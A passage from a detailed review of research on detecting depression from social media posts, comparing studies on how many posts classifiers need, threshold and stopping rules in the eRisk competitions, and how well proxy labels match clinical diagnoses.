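BERT could take in at most about 40,000 tokens per user, so for BERT "all" does not quite mean every post. Accuracy rises with every step but is still well below its final level after 400 posts. Logistic regression on word counts, the simplest of the four classifiers, started at 0.38 with a tuned threshold and gained only ten points from the full history. The CNN gained 25, so the better classifiers also lose the most when the history is short.

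The 0.03 in the first row is a poor measure of the information in 100 posts. At that length, the CNN found only 1.7% of the diagnosed users, although 96% of its flags were correct. Its scores depend on the amount of text as well as the content, and with 100 posts they are so low that the best cut-off is between 0.01 and 0.02.

Kulkarni and colleagues therefore let the threshold depend on the length of the history. They found the best threshold for several lengths and fitted a straight line through the results. For the CNN, a user with *n* posts gets a flag if

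score > 0.000159 × *n* − 0.0039

A score of 0.04 is thus enough to flag a user after 200 posts, when the threshold is 0.028, but not after 400, when it is 0.060. The threshold never rises above the value that suits complete histories, and it is the same for all users with 165 posts or fewer. When the researchers gave the CNN only the first fifth of each user's posts, this rule raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.61. Recall rose from 15% to 52%, and precision fell from 99% to 75%.

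Tuning a separate threshold for each history length is easy and sensible, and anyone who applies a classifier to users with histories of different lengths needs something like it. But it only corrects the scale of the scores. Even with tuned thresholds, the CNN does far worse on 100 posts than on complete histories, and the remaining gap is due to missing information.

Kulkarni and colleagues also compared users with long and short histories, dividing them at the median of 646 posts and giving the classifiers everything each user had written. The CNN scored 0.80 on users above the median and 0.37 on those below it. Tuning the threshold raised the lower score to 0.44 and left the higher one unchanged. Even the tuned score is below the 0.53 that the CNN achieved on the first 300 posts of all users. People who post little may be harder to classify than frequent posters were at the same stage,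 in which case tests on shortened histories of heavy users overstate accuracy for real newcomers. Everyone in the collection had written at least 100 posts before mentioning a diagnosis, so these results don't show how accurate the classifiers are for people with only five posts.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic?

Much of the difference between an F1 of 0.43 from 100 posts and 0.88 from three comes from the share of users with the positive label, which strongly affects F1. That share was about half in Utsa's sample and 8% in Yates and colleagues' collection. Flagging every user would give an F1 of 0.67 in Utsa's sample and 0.15 in Yates and colleagues' collection.

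A rough conversion is possible. With 100 posts and a tuned threshold, the CNN found 45% of the diagnosed users and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the control users. In a sample that was half diagnosed, the same two rates would give an F1 of 0.60. The best threshold for such a sample would be lower, and if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, resetting it would bring F1 to roughly 0.78. Going the other way, Utsa's three-post classifier would score about 0.64 in a sample with 8% positives, unless Utsa reset its threshold as well. (In the general population the share is smaller again, which matters a great deal for screening.)

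Most of the gap between the two studies' scores disappears once they have the same mix of users. The remaining gap is still notable because the classifier with the lower score was given 33 times as many posts. The most likely reasons for it are that Utsa's classifier was given posts from anxiety forums, which Yates and colleagues deleted, and that its control users came from other forums, whereas Yates and colleagues used matched controls.

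### Earliest posts, latest posts

In Yates and colleagues' collection, users' early posts are somewhat less informative than their later ones. With 1,500 posts per user, the researchers' network reached an F1 of 0.57 on the earliest posts, 0.64 on the latest and 0.65 on posts picked at random. Kulkarni and colleagues found the same order with 100 posts per user and tuned thresholds. The CNN scored 0.43 on the first 100, 0.46 on the last 100 and 0.48 on a random 100.

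Random posts probably do best because posts scattered over several years have less in common than consecutive ones, so their average contains more information, as the variance formula implies. *It's Just a Matter of Time* (Bucur, Cosma and colleagues, 2023) gives a related reason to sample at random, since a run of consecutive posts may fall in a period when a depressed person feels well. Its random-sampling version reached an F1 of 0.90 on a Reddit collection in which 38% of the users had stated a diagnosis. A newcomer's first three posts are consecutive, so a classifier that sees only those posts gets neither benefit of random sampling.

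Apart from Utsa's, the study that looks most favourable to short histories is *SERCNN* (Tay, Lim and Chong, 2022). It used a Twitter collection of real accounts, 1,401 from people who had said they had depression and 1,401 from control users. The network joins a user's tweets into one "diary", represents each word with two ready-made embeddings (one learned from tweets, one from Wikipedia and news), and picks out telling phrases of up to three words. It has about 2% as many parameters as BERT. The researchers trained it on each user's earliest or latest 10, 30 or 100 tweets.

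| Tweets per user | F1, earliest | F1, latest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| 30 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| 100 | 0.918 | 0.911 |
| All | 0.933 | 0.933 |

A classifier that sees only ten of a user's tweets scores within eight points of one that sees the full collection, and it makes no difference whether the ten are the first or the last. Tay and colleagues take this as a sign that depressive symptoms persist through the month, as the diagnostic criteria require.

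A simpler explanation is that depressed users may well have been tweeting about their illness before they announced it. The collection covers one month per user, and for depressed users that is the month leading up to the tweet announcing their diagnosis, so their "earliest" tweets come at most about four weeks before it. Tay and colleagues removed the announcement itself but did not remove other tweets about depression. The test supports a narrower claim, that ten tweets from shortly before a public disclosure differ from ten tweets by other people.

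Depressed users also posted less, averaging 165 tweets in the month compared with 799 for control users. At those rates, ten tweets cover nearly two days for a depressed user but only nine hours for a control user. The classifier could detect some of this difference, for instance if tweets from a single afternoon stick to one subject.

*Few-Shot Learning for Mental Disorder Detection* (2024) tested a method that prompts a language model with a single month of each user's posts, ending 2, 4, 8 or 24 weeks before the onset of depression. The paper reports that the method still performed satisfactorily and that the shorter history made little difference. This result could be promising for early warning, but it would also occur if the method picked up something lasting, such as a gloomy temperament or an interest in certain subjects. In that case, the method would flag the same people whether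 or not an episode was approaching.

Other Twitter research also supports Kulkarni and colleagues' conclusion that more text helps. *Monitoring Depression Trend on Twitter during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reports more reliable judgements when more of a user's text is available, and *Dynamic Graph Representation Learning for Depression Screening with Transformer* (2023) reports better performance with more tweets per user in each period. The second paper also suggests that information about a user's friends could improve detection. A new account has few posts and few friends, so a classifier can gain little from either.

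### People who had not yet asked for help

*Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to testing real early detection. The researchers found 6,337 people through ten general forums, including the three that supplied Utsa's control posts. They downloaded each person's public history and checked who went on to post in a mental health forum. 766 people (12.1%) did, and half of them had been posting elsewhere for more than a year and a half before their first post there. The classifiers saw only what people had written before that post.

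The label is still a proxy, and it is broad because the forums covered ADHD, bipolar disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder as well as depression and anxiety. But the control users are real people, and both groups came from the same forums, so a classifier cannot succeed just by distinguishing r/Anxiety posts from r/AskReddit posts.

Ahmed and colleagues measured success with the C-index, which is similar to AUC. It is the chance that, of two users, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who reaches a mental health forum sooner, and guessing gives 0.5. A model based on word counts scored 0.677 with each user's ten most recent posts and 0.763 with all of them. Utsa's ten-post AUC was 0.93. The measures differ, and predicting what someone will do next year is harder than recognising what they are doing now, but most of the gap between the scores seems to come from the design features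 that Ahmed and colleagues changed.

The ten posts were also each person's last ten. For people who turned to a mental health forum, these came just before they did so, when the signal was strongest. Words from the later half of people's posting histories gave a C-index of 0.770, compared with 0.742 for the earlier half. A person's first ten posts would probably give a C-index below 0.677.

The ranking scores make the model look better than it is at picking out individuals. To measure that ability, Ahmed and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages precision over all levels of recall. Their text models scored between 0.24 and 0.31, at least twice the 0.12 expected from guessing. The models therefore detect a real signal, but most of the people they flagged would not have posted in a mental health forum by the end of the study.

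Ahmed and colleagues got better rankings from behaviour than from words, with a C-index of 0.797 from features such as the number of posts and the number of different forums. A more flexible model raised that to 0.941. Both figures are suspect because the model ranks people by the time between their first observed post and the event. People whom the researchers observed for longer had more time to post, so the number of posts partly reveals the time being predicted. On the precision-recall measure, the behavioural features scored only 0.16, barely better than guessing. Some of the improvement from ten posts to complete histories might have the same cause, if the word counts also reflect how much a person has written.

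### Do language models need fewer posts?

Language models might classify users with short posting histories more accurately than classifiers that learn everything from labelled users, because language models already have general knowledge of how distressed people write. The tests from 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence on this, because they mostly cover single posts or long histories.

*Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (Gulino and Petrucci, 2026) is typical. The study used large language models to identify which of eight emotions linked to depression a Reddit post expresses. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.75 without any training examples, compared with 0.80 for an older model trained for the task. The study then applied the method to 469,692 comments from four forums. It reports results for posts and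 communities, but does not assess whether any particular user is depressed.

Post length makes little difference in tests where each post has its own label. *Generating Medically-Informed Explanations for Depression Detection using LLMs* (2025) reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.845 for posts of fewer than 50 words, 0.885 for posts of 50 to 150 words and 0.892 for longer ones. A short post can be enough in these tests because whoever labeled it also saw only that post.

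The same reasoning applies to severity. *Early Identification of Depression Severity Levels on Reddit Using Ordinal Classification* (2022), a Web Conference paper, sorts Reddit posts into four levels of depression and analyzes the minimum number of posts needed to identify the level. Its labels come from applying clinical questionnaires and annotation schemes to the posts themselves. In one of its two data sets each user has a single post, so one post is sufficient there by construction. A minimum found this way measures how much text a model needs to agree with somebody who read the same text. The model could need much more text to agree with a clinician who spoke to the writer.

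Xu and colleagues, whose labels come from users' own questionnaire answers, varied the number of posts. With ten posts per symptom instead of 25, the share of answers that their method reproduced fell from 42% to 39.7%, and with 40 posts it fell to 39.3%. The share of users placed in the right severity band fell from 40% to 30% with ten posts and to 33% with 40. Accuracy changed little overall, apart from a peak at 25 posts. Xu and colleagues tried seven settings on the same 2020 data that they used for their headline figures, so the peak may be partly luck. The system also picked the ten posts from a user's entire history, which might run to hundreds of posts, and used a profile built from that whole history. Posts selected this way are far more informative than a user's first ten.

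A direct test would give a current language model the first three, five and ten posts of real users who had just joined a platform, and compare its judgements with questionnaires or interviews. Such a test would not be expensive, but none of these studies includes one.

### Why the scores differ so much

The table puts the main results side by side. The F1 scores from Kulkarni and colleagues are for tuned thresholds.

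| Study | Positive label | Control users | Share with label | Posts seen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utsa | Posted in an anxiety forum | Strangers' posts in groups | About half | First 3 | F1 0.88 |
| | | | | First 10 | F1 0.88 |
| Tay and colleagues | Stated diagnosis on Twitter | Real accounts | Half | Earliest 10 of one month | F1 0.86 |
| | | | | Earliest 100 of one month | F1 0.92 |
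| Yates and colleagues | Stated diagnosis on Reddit, mental health posts deleted | Real accounts, matched by forum and activity | 8% | Earliest 400 | F1 0.51 |
| | | | | Random 1,500 | F1 0.65 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, CNN | As above | As above | 8% | First 100 | F1 0.43 |
| | | | | All | F1 0.68 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, BERT | As above | As above | 8% | First 100 | F1 0.40 |
| | | | | All | F1 0.65 |
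| Ahmed and colleagues, word counts | Later posted in a mental health forum | Real accounts from the same forums | 12% | Last 10 before that post | C-index 0.68 |
| | | | | All before that post | C-index 0.76 |

The number of posts explains little of the spread between studies. Tay and colleagues and Kulkarni and colleagues both used 100 posts and a stated diagnosis, but scored 0.92 and 0.43 respectively. By the rough conversion above, perhaps 0.35 of that difference reflects the share of users with the label. The rest presumably reflects the text available to the classifiers. Users in the higher-scoring study were weeks away from announcing a diagnosis and free to talk about it, while researchers had removed every mention of it from the histories used in the other.

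Within a single dataset, having more posts per user helps most when the task is hardest. Using all of a user's posts instead of 100 raised the score of Kulkarni's CNN by 25 points, but that of Tay's network by only one or two. A few posts are enough to identify people who openly discuss their illness, so further posts add little. Evidence is sparse when people don't discuss it, and a classifier needs hundreds of their posts. Early detection is mainly useful for this second group, since the first already know something is wrong.

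The table's only figure for three posts comes from Utsa, the only study without real control users. For newcomers who have not yet mentioned any trouble, the closest evidence is Ahmed and colleagues' figure of 0.68, which is based on ten posts written just before the person sought support.

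## When has a system read enough to raise an alert?

Most of the tests described so far used a number of posts fixed in advance. After each new post, a system that follows a live account must either flag the user or wait for more. Waiting provides more evidence but delays any help. Researchers have studied this choice mainly through the eRisk competitions, which have run every year since 2017 as part of CLEF, a European forum for testing search and language technology.

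### How the competition works

Each team connects its program to the organisers' server, which releases users' writings in chronological order. After each release, the program submits a decision on every user, and the server waits for these decisions before releasing the next writings. The program can change a decision to wait in any later round, but it can't withdraw a flag. With each decision it also submits a risk score, so the organisers can judge how well it ranks users as well as whom it flags.

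This format dates from 2019. In the first two years the organisers released histories in large chunks, so the number of writings a system needed before an alert could only be measured roughly. *IRIT at e-Risk 2018* (2018) gives the example of a user with 100 writings per chunk whom a system flags after the third chunk. The delay counts as 300 writings, even if the fifth post was the revealing one.

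The eRisk competition ran tasks on early detection of depression in 2017, 2018, 2022 and 2025, and on anorexia, self-harm or gambling problems in other years (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, 2025). *eRisk 2026* (Perez, Parapar and Wang, 2026) announced another round on depression and a new task on ADHD symptoms. No edition has had a task on anxiety, so the evidence on when to stop reading covers depression but not anxiety, and it comes from Reddit. MentalRiskES, a separate campaign for Spanish, ran in 2026 within IberLEF, a forum for Spanish and other Iberian languages (*Results and Working Notes Submission*, 2026).

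eRisk began with the 2016 collection described earlier, in which the depressed users' histories lack only the post that stated the diagnosis. Any other posts about depression stayed in, and Losada and Crestani mention that many of the diagnosis statements came from the depression forum itself. A depressed user's history may therefore contain plenty of openly depressed writing, unlike the histories in Yates and colleagues' collection.

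The 2025 collection has the same format, with 102 depressed users and 807 controls, but it defines "a writing" differently. In earlier collections, a writing was one post or comment by the user. In 2025 it became a whole discussion thread in which the user took part, including everyone else's contributions. Threads involving depressed users averaged 65 comments of 34 words, or about 2,200 words, most of them presumably by other people. Eight such threads contain over 17,000 words, whereas eight average items in the 2016 collection contained about 220.

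Parapar and colleagues included the replies because a remark can look neutral until one sees what it answers. That is a fair reason, but the server releases whole threads, including replies written after the user's comment. A later reply such as "I'm so sorry, have you talked to your doctor?" is good evidence about the user's comment, but a live system would have to wait for it.

### Putting a price on delay

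Losada and Crestani proposed Early Risk Detection Error (ERDE) together with their collection. Every user adds a cost, and ERDE is the average over all users, so lower is better. A depressed user whom the system never flags costs 1. A control user whom it flags costs a small amount, which eRisk set to the share of depressed users in the data, and a control user whom it leaves alone costs nothing. A correct flag after *k* writings costs

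1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − o))

where *o* is the number of writings at which the cost reaches one half. The organisers report two versions, ERDE5 (*o* = 5) and ERDE50 (*o* = 50).

Since 2019 they have also reported latency-weighted F1, which Sadeque and colleagues had proposed. Here a correct flag after *k* writings carries a penalty of

−1 + 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−p(k − 1)))

with *p* = 0.0078. The system's speed is 1 minus the median penalty over its correct flags, and latency-weighted F1 is F1 multiplied by speed. The two formulas disagree a great deal about what counts as late:

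| Writings read before a correct flag | Cost in ERDE5 | Cost in ERDE50 | Penalty in latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 142 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Under ERDE5, a correct flag at the eighth writing scores barely better than no flag at all, while under ERDE50 it is as good as a flag at the first. Latency-weighted F1 changes little between three writings and ten, because Sadeque and colleagues chose *p* so that the penalty reaches one half at a typical user's total number of posts. The organisers took their value of *p* from the 2017 data. A system with an F1 of 0.80 would score 0.79 if it typically flagged users after three writings and 0.77 if it needed ten.

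Parapar and colleagues criticise ERDE because its penalty for delay jumps to 1 almost as soon as it starts to rise, and because its scores are hard to interpret. They also note that a perfect system, which flags every depressed user at the first writing, still gets an error above 0 (0.02 in the first row), and that when the organisers released writings in chunks, users with long histories affected the score quite differently from users with short ones. They reject a variant that measures delay as a percentage of the user's writings, since nobody knows in advance how much a user will write.

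In the 2025 data, the share of depressed users was 0.11. If that is also the penalty for a false flag, missing one depressed user counts as much as wrongly flagging nine healthy ones. A system that flagged nobody would score 0.11, and one that flagged everybody at the first writing would score slightly better, at 0.10. Useful scores therefore run only from 0 to about 0.10, and the organisers report them to two decimals, which makes them hard to interpret.

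None of these curves comes from clinical evidence. Losada and Crestani adapted theirs from a competition on summarising events as they unfold, and nobody has measured how much more a patient benefits from a flag at the third post than at the tenth. The measures also count delay in writings rather than days. The depressed users in the 2025 collection took part in one thread every 4.3 days on average, so eight threads would take about five weeks. Someone who posts ten times in one bad night would pass that count by morning.

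### The cost of looking again and again

In most systems, a classifier estimates the probability of depression from the posts it has read so far, and a stopping rule determines from the sequence of estimates when to flag the user. The obvious stopping rule is a fixed threshold, which flags the user the first time the estimate exceeds, say, 0.5.

Losada and Crestani compared this rule with deciding after a set number of writings. They trained one logistic regression classifier on word counts and tested it on 406 users, 54 of them depressed.

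| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide after 10 writings | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Decide after 100 writings | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Decide after 500 writings | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Decide after all writings | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Flag as soon as the estimate exceeds 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Flag as soon as the estimate exceeds 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Flag as soon as the estimate exceeds 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

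With the 0.5 threshold, the system found about 42 of the 54 depressed users, compared with 35 when it read everything before deciding. But it also wrongly flagged about 63 control users instead of 29, because each additional check gives a control user another chance to exceed the threshold, and the system can't withdraw a flag. The 0.5 threshold still had the best ERDE of all the rules, because it flagged users early and ERDE penalizes false flags only lightly.

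Suppose a control user's estimate has a 5% chance of exceeding the alert threshold at each check, independently of the other checks. Over 100 checks, the chance of at least one false alert is 99%. Requiring three consecutive estimates above the threshold lowers that chance to about 1%. Sadeque and colleagues introduced this kind of rule, which they called a risk window. In practice the benefit is smaller, because successive estimates use nearly the same text and are therefore far from independent.

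The system that won in 2025, described by Zi, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *HIT-SCIR@eRisk2025*, shows how much smaller. It keeps a buffer of each user's most symptom-like posts, selected by questionnaire as described earlier, and takes a vote among three trained networks. Each team could enter five versions, and Zi and colleagues entered the same system five times with different stopping rules, which allows an unusually clean comparison of the rules.

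| Threshold | Rounds in a row | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median threads read | ERDE5 | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

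Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changed almost nothing. Requiring three rounds in a row reduced the number of wrongly flagged control users from about 38 to about 29, but it missed two more depressed users and doubled the median number of threads read. The version that waits longest is the best of the five by F1 and the worst by ERDE5, and all five have the same ERDE50 of 0.03.

The patient version flagged some depressed users much later than its median of eight threads. The six depressed users it missed and its 29 false flags account for only about 0.01 of its ERDE50. The other 0.02 must come from correct flags raised around the 50th thread or later, and the formula implies that at least 14 of the 96 correct flags were that late. At the average pace, 50 threads take seven months.

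The F1 of 0.85 can't be compared directly with the 0.43 that Kulkarni and colleagues' network reached with 100 posts, because the users in the 0.85 test were free to discuss their depression and the system could also read the replies they received.

### Why so many teams flagged nearly everyone

Twelve teams entered 50 system versions in the 2025 task. Flagging every user would give a precision of 0.11, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.20, and eight versions scored exactly that. Of the 50 versions, 21 had a recall of at least 0.93 and a precision of at most 0.24. *FU-TU-DFKI@eRisk 2025* (Kara, Martín Peña and Raithel, 2025) describes its system, which reached an F1 of 0.29, as tending toward overdiagnosis.

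One likely cause is that the 2025 training data contained users' posts without the surrounding threads. Teams therefore trained their classifiers on a different kind of text from the test data, which also had much more text per user. To address this, Zi and colleagues had a language model invent comments for the training posts and then summarise them. Other teams relied on the stopping rule to limit the errors of a poorly fitted classifier, but the five entries that Saad, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) report in *Contextualized Early Detection of Depression* suggest that this helps little.

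Two of their entries used the same classifier. With a plain threshold of 0.5, it flagged everyone, typically at the first thread. A rule that waited for at least five threads and required the last five estimates to average over 0.7 raised precision only from 0.11 to 0.14. A third entry used a nearly identical rule with a different classifier, which read a summary of at most 200 words instead of the raw thread. Changing the classifier and its input improved precision far more than changing the rule had, to 0.72. The third entry's F1 was 0.75, the best of the five.

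Saad and colleagues also tried lowering the threshold as evidence accumulates, from 0.9 after one post to 0.7 after five or more, and reached an F1 of 0.68. Kulkarni and colleagues instead raise the threshold with the number of posts, because their classifier scored short histories too low. A falling threshold suits a classifier whose early scores tend to be high or erratic and so need a stricter standard. Developers need to test which direction works for each classifier.

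### Ranking users instead of flagging them

The risk scores avoid the stopping problem, since a human expert could start at the top of the list. For each system, the organisers calculate the precision among its ten highest-ranked users and NDCG@100 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which measures how many of the top hundred users are depressed and gives more credit for those near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one in this collection would score about 0.11.

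After a single thread, all ten of the users whom the winning system ranked highest were depressed. Its NDCG@100 was 0.58, which means that roughly half of the top hundred were depressed. That score rose to 0.84 after 100 threads (0.83 for the version with the best F1), or roughly eight in ten, and to 0.90 after 1,000. The system therefore found the ten clearest cases almost immediately, and further reading improved its ranking of the people below them.

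A team called Lotu-Ixa probably had the competition's strongest result for detecting depression from only a post or two. The best version of its system found 78% of the depressed users, and half of these correct flags came at the first thread. Its precision was 0.53, so almost half of its flags were wrong, in a group where depressed users were nearly three times as common as WHO estimates they are in the general population.

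Some systems ranked users less accurately after reading more text. The summarising system of Saad and colleagues had the best ranking after one thread, with an NDCG@100 of 0.62, but fell to 0.26 after 1,000. Another team, UET-Psyche-Warriors, fell from about 0.43 after one thread to 0.11 after 100, no better than chance, although its best F1 was a respectable 0.73. Perhaps the team's program stopped updating the scores of users it had already flagged. If so, its flags would be unaffected, but its ranking would badly mislead an expert working down the list.

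### Learning when to stop

All of these stopping rules are hand-made. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, trained a small neural network to take the decision instead. In each round, it receives five numbers:

- the classifier's current estimate
- the number of the round
- the number of words so far (on a logarithmic scale)
- the change in the estimate since the last round
- the highest estimate so far

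The system estimates the probability that it should flag the user now. It flags the user when this probability has been at least 0.5 for three rounds in a row, but never before the fifth round, so it could not act on three posts even if they were conclusive.

Chiu describes the network as directly optimised for ERDE50, which slightly overstates the metric's role, because ERDE50 only determined when training ended. The network learned to reproduce labels that Chiu assigned to each round. For each depressed user, the first round in which the classifier's estimate exceeded 0.5 was labelled "flag" and every other round "wait". For control users, every round was labelled "wait". An attempt to train the network by reinforcement learning, which would have been closer to the description, produced a network that flagged every user.

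In cross-validation on the 2025 users, the learned rule had an average ERDE50 of 0.029, compared with 0.037 for a fixed threshold. That is an improvement of 21%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely (0.012 to 0.046 and 0.015 to 0.059). The official 2026 test, with 523 new users and up to 500 threads each, was less kind:

| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | ERDE50 | Latency-weighted F1 | Median threads read |
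|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, three rounds in a row | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 9 |
| Threshold falling from 0.85 to 0.5, one round | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 14 |
| Learned rule | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Learned rule, classifier also reads other people's posts | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 8 |

Chiu concludes that the learned rule outperforms the others on the test set. It beats the fixed threshold by 0.01 on ERDE50 but does worse on F1. The only clear gain in the table came from giving the classifier the other people's posts in the thread, which raised precision from 0.71 to 0.80. Chiu attributes this to the classifier better distinguishing people who are depressed from people who are comforting someone who is.

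Chiu also found that depressed users in the 2025 data wrote about 2.6 times as much text as control users at every stage, and gave the word count to both the classifier and the stopping network. The system may therefore be partly detecting how much people write, and Chiu didn't test it without the word count. The difference in length may not hold for depressed people in general, because people who tell strangers about a diagnosis may well be those who write long posts.

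Sixteen teams took part in 2026. According to Chiu's table of the official results, the best F1 was 0.83, at a median of nine threads, and the runner-up reached 0.82 at a median of four. These scores are about the same as the year before, although teams could now train on real threads. The comparison is loose because the users were different. The table lists DeepCare last of ten teams, with a precision of 0.95 and an F1 of only 0.71, which implies that it missed around four in ten depressed users. A platform mainly concerned with avoiding wrong flags might still prefer it to the winner.

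### Users for whom waiting makes no difference

Stopping rules are based on the assumption that a doubtful case will become clearer as the system reads more, and for many users it does. Chiu shows one depressed user whose estimate hovered around the threshold before settling above it at the 16th round, and another whose estimate jumped at the ninth round, dropped again and then rose for good.

Others never become clearer. Nine control users in Chiu's validation data had estimates above 0.97 and got a flag at the sixth or seventh round from every version of the system. They write with sympathy about other people's depression, or about past episodes of their own, and by the estimates alone they look the same as the depressed users. Requiring five or ten rounds in a row would not have spared them. Selecting posts by their resemblance to questionnaire items made matters worse, and ERDE50 doubled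 from 0.027 to 0.055, because the selection kept exactly the posts in which these people talk about depression. (In the winning system of 2025 such a selection worked well, perhaps because Zi and colleagues trained it together with the classifier.)

Every version missed the same three depressed users. They presumably belong to the test set, since the fixed threshold missed nobody among the validation users. The estimates for these users never exceeded 0.30 in hundreds of threads, and a larger text encoder did no better on the one user for whom Chiu reports the comparison. Across the whole test set, Chiu's systems failed to flag 29% to 35% of the depressed users, although they could read up to 500 threads and raise a flag after any of them.

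## Do these classifiers identify people who are ill?

Nearly all the scores reported so far measure agreement with a proxy label. To test whether the classifiers also recognise illness, researchers need participants who are willing to share their posts and whose condition has been established by interview, questionnaire or medical record.

### From Twitter users to hospital patients

In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum, De Choudhury and colleagues (2019) directly tested whether these classifiers identify people who are ill. They studied schizophrenia, but the proxy labels they tested are the kinds that depression researchers use.

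In one study, researchers trained three classifiers on Twitter users, each with a different criterion for labelling users as having schizophrenia. The first used 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation, and the second used 412 people who had stated a diagnosis. For the third, two psychiatrists read each stated diagnosis with the ten tweets before it and the ten after, and kept the 153 people whose statements they judged genuine. The control users were other Twitter users with similar numbers of tweets and followers who had never mentioned schizophrenia. The researchers trained a fourth classifier on 68 hospital patients and 46 healthy volunteers, whose condition clinicians had established by examination. All four classifiers used word counts and LIWC categories, and the researchers tested them on the same additional 20 patients and nine volunteers.

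| Positive label in training | AUC on users like those in training | AUC on patients and volunteers | Patients flagged (of 20) | Volunteers flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| States a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| States a diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

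The classifier trained on followers performed best on its own kind of data but worst on patients, with an AUC of 0.20. This means it gave the patient the higher score in only about 36 of the 180 possible pairs of a patient and a volunteer. With so few people, guessing would produce an AUC between roughly 0.27 and 0.73. The two classifiers trained on stated diagnoses were therefore not detectably better than guessing in this test, and the one trained on followers was worse than guessing.

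The followers' classifier went wrong because it weighted "mental health", "illness", "help" and "thanks" heavily as evidence of schizophrenia. People who campaign, care for a relative or give advice use these words, but the patients seldom did. It also flagged a healthy volunteer who had apparently joked about being "mentally ill" for using a phone in day mode. The classifier trained on genuine-looking statements missed a patient who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies. Ernala and colleagues conclude that these classifiers learn how people write when they open up about an illness online, which their patients did not do.

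The design probably exaggerates the failure, though. The three classifiers were trained on tweets, but 99% of the posts by patients and volunteers came from Facebook. The researchers argue that the two platforms' language is equivalent, citing similarity scores of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers. Yet they count a score of 0.907 on a closely related measure, comparing the followers' tweets with the patients' posts, as evidence of a mismatch. The patients' histories were also far longer, with a median of over 28,000 posts, compared with 320 to 1,682 in the proxy data sets. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change of platform and the amount of text rather than from the labels.

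### Moving to another platform

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained classifiers to detect depression in users of several platforms and found that accuracy fell substantially whenever they moved a classifier from one platform to another. They also identified several confounds that can lead researchers to overestimate accuracy within a single data set.

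Newer networks still perform worse when tested across platforms. In *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures*, MentalBERT reached an F1 of 0.918 on the kind of data it was trained on, but scores fell consistently in cross-platform tests.

Classifiers can lose accuracy on a new platform because some of the patterns they learn are specific to the platform they were trained on. For example, a word-count classifier may learn from Reddit that Pokémon traders are rarely depressed. That pattern is useless on a platform without Pokémon traders, and it makes the classifier less accurate on one where depressed teenagers like the game. Researchers also choose control users differently for each data set, so a classifier trained to separate depressed users from one kind of control may face a different kind elsewhere.

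### The same tweets with two labels

A test that keeps people, platform and posts the same and changes only the label avoids these complications. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test on 1,006 Twitter users, nearly all recruited through a site for paid online work. They completed questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health, and shared their tweets.

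The researchers trained the same type of classifier with two definitions of depression. Under the first, users counted as depressed if they scored above the usual cut-off on the depression questionnaire. Under the second, they counted as depressed if they had posted a tweet containing a word that begins with "depress", which 44% had done. The researchers then left out every day on which a user had posted such a tweet, so the classifier could not see the words that had produced the label.

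| Label | Accuracy | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score | 57% | 0.57 | 52% | 37% |
| Tweeted a word beginning with "depress" | 84% | 0.83 | 77% | 11% |

Only half of the users with the keyword label scored above the cut-off on the questionnaire. The published error rates imply that around 45% of all participants did, so about 40% of the users who had never tweeted the keyword must have done so. Tweeting about depression was therefore weak evidence of having many symptoms of it, even though a classifier could recognise quite well which users had tweeted about it.

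People who tweet about depression may share other writing habits, which would make the keyword label easy to predict even after the keywords are removed. Another possible explanation is that they tweet more. About 2% of the days with tweets contained a keyword. If those days were spread evenly, someone who tweeted on ten days would have an 18% chance of getting the label, and someone who tweeted on 100 days would have an 87% chance. The classifier's features included the amount written per day, so part of its success could come from recognising people who write a lot.

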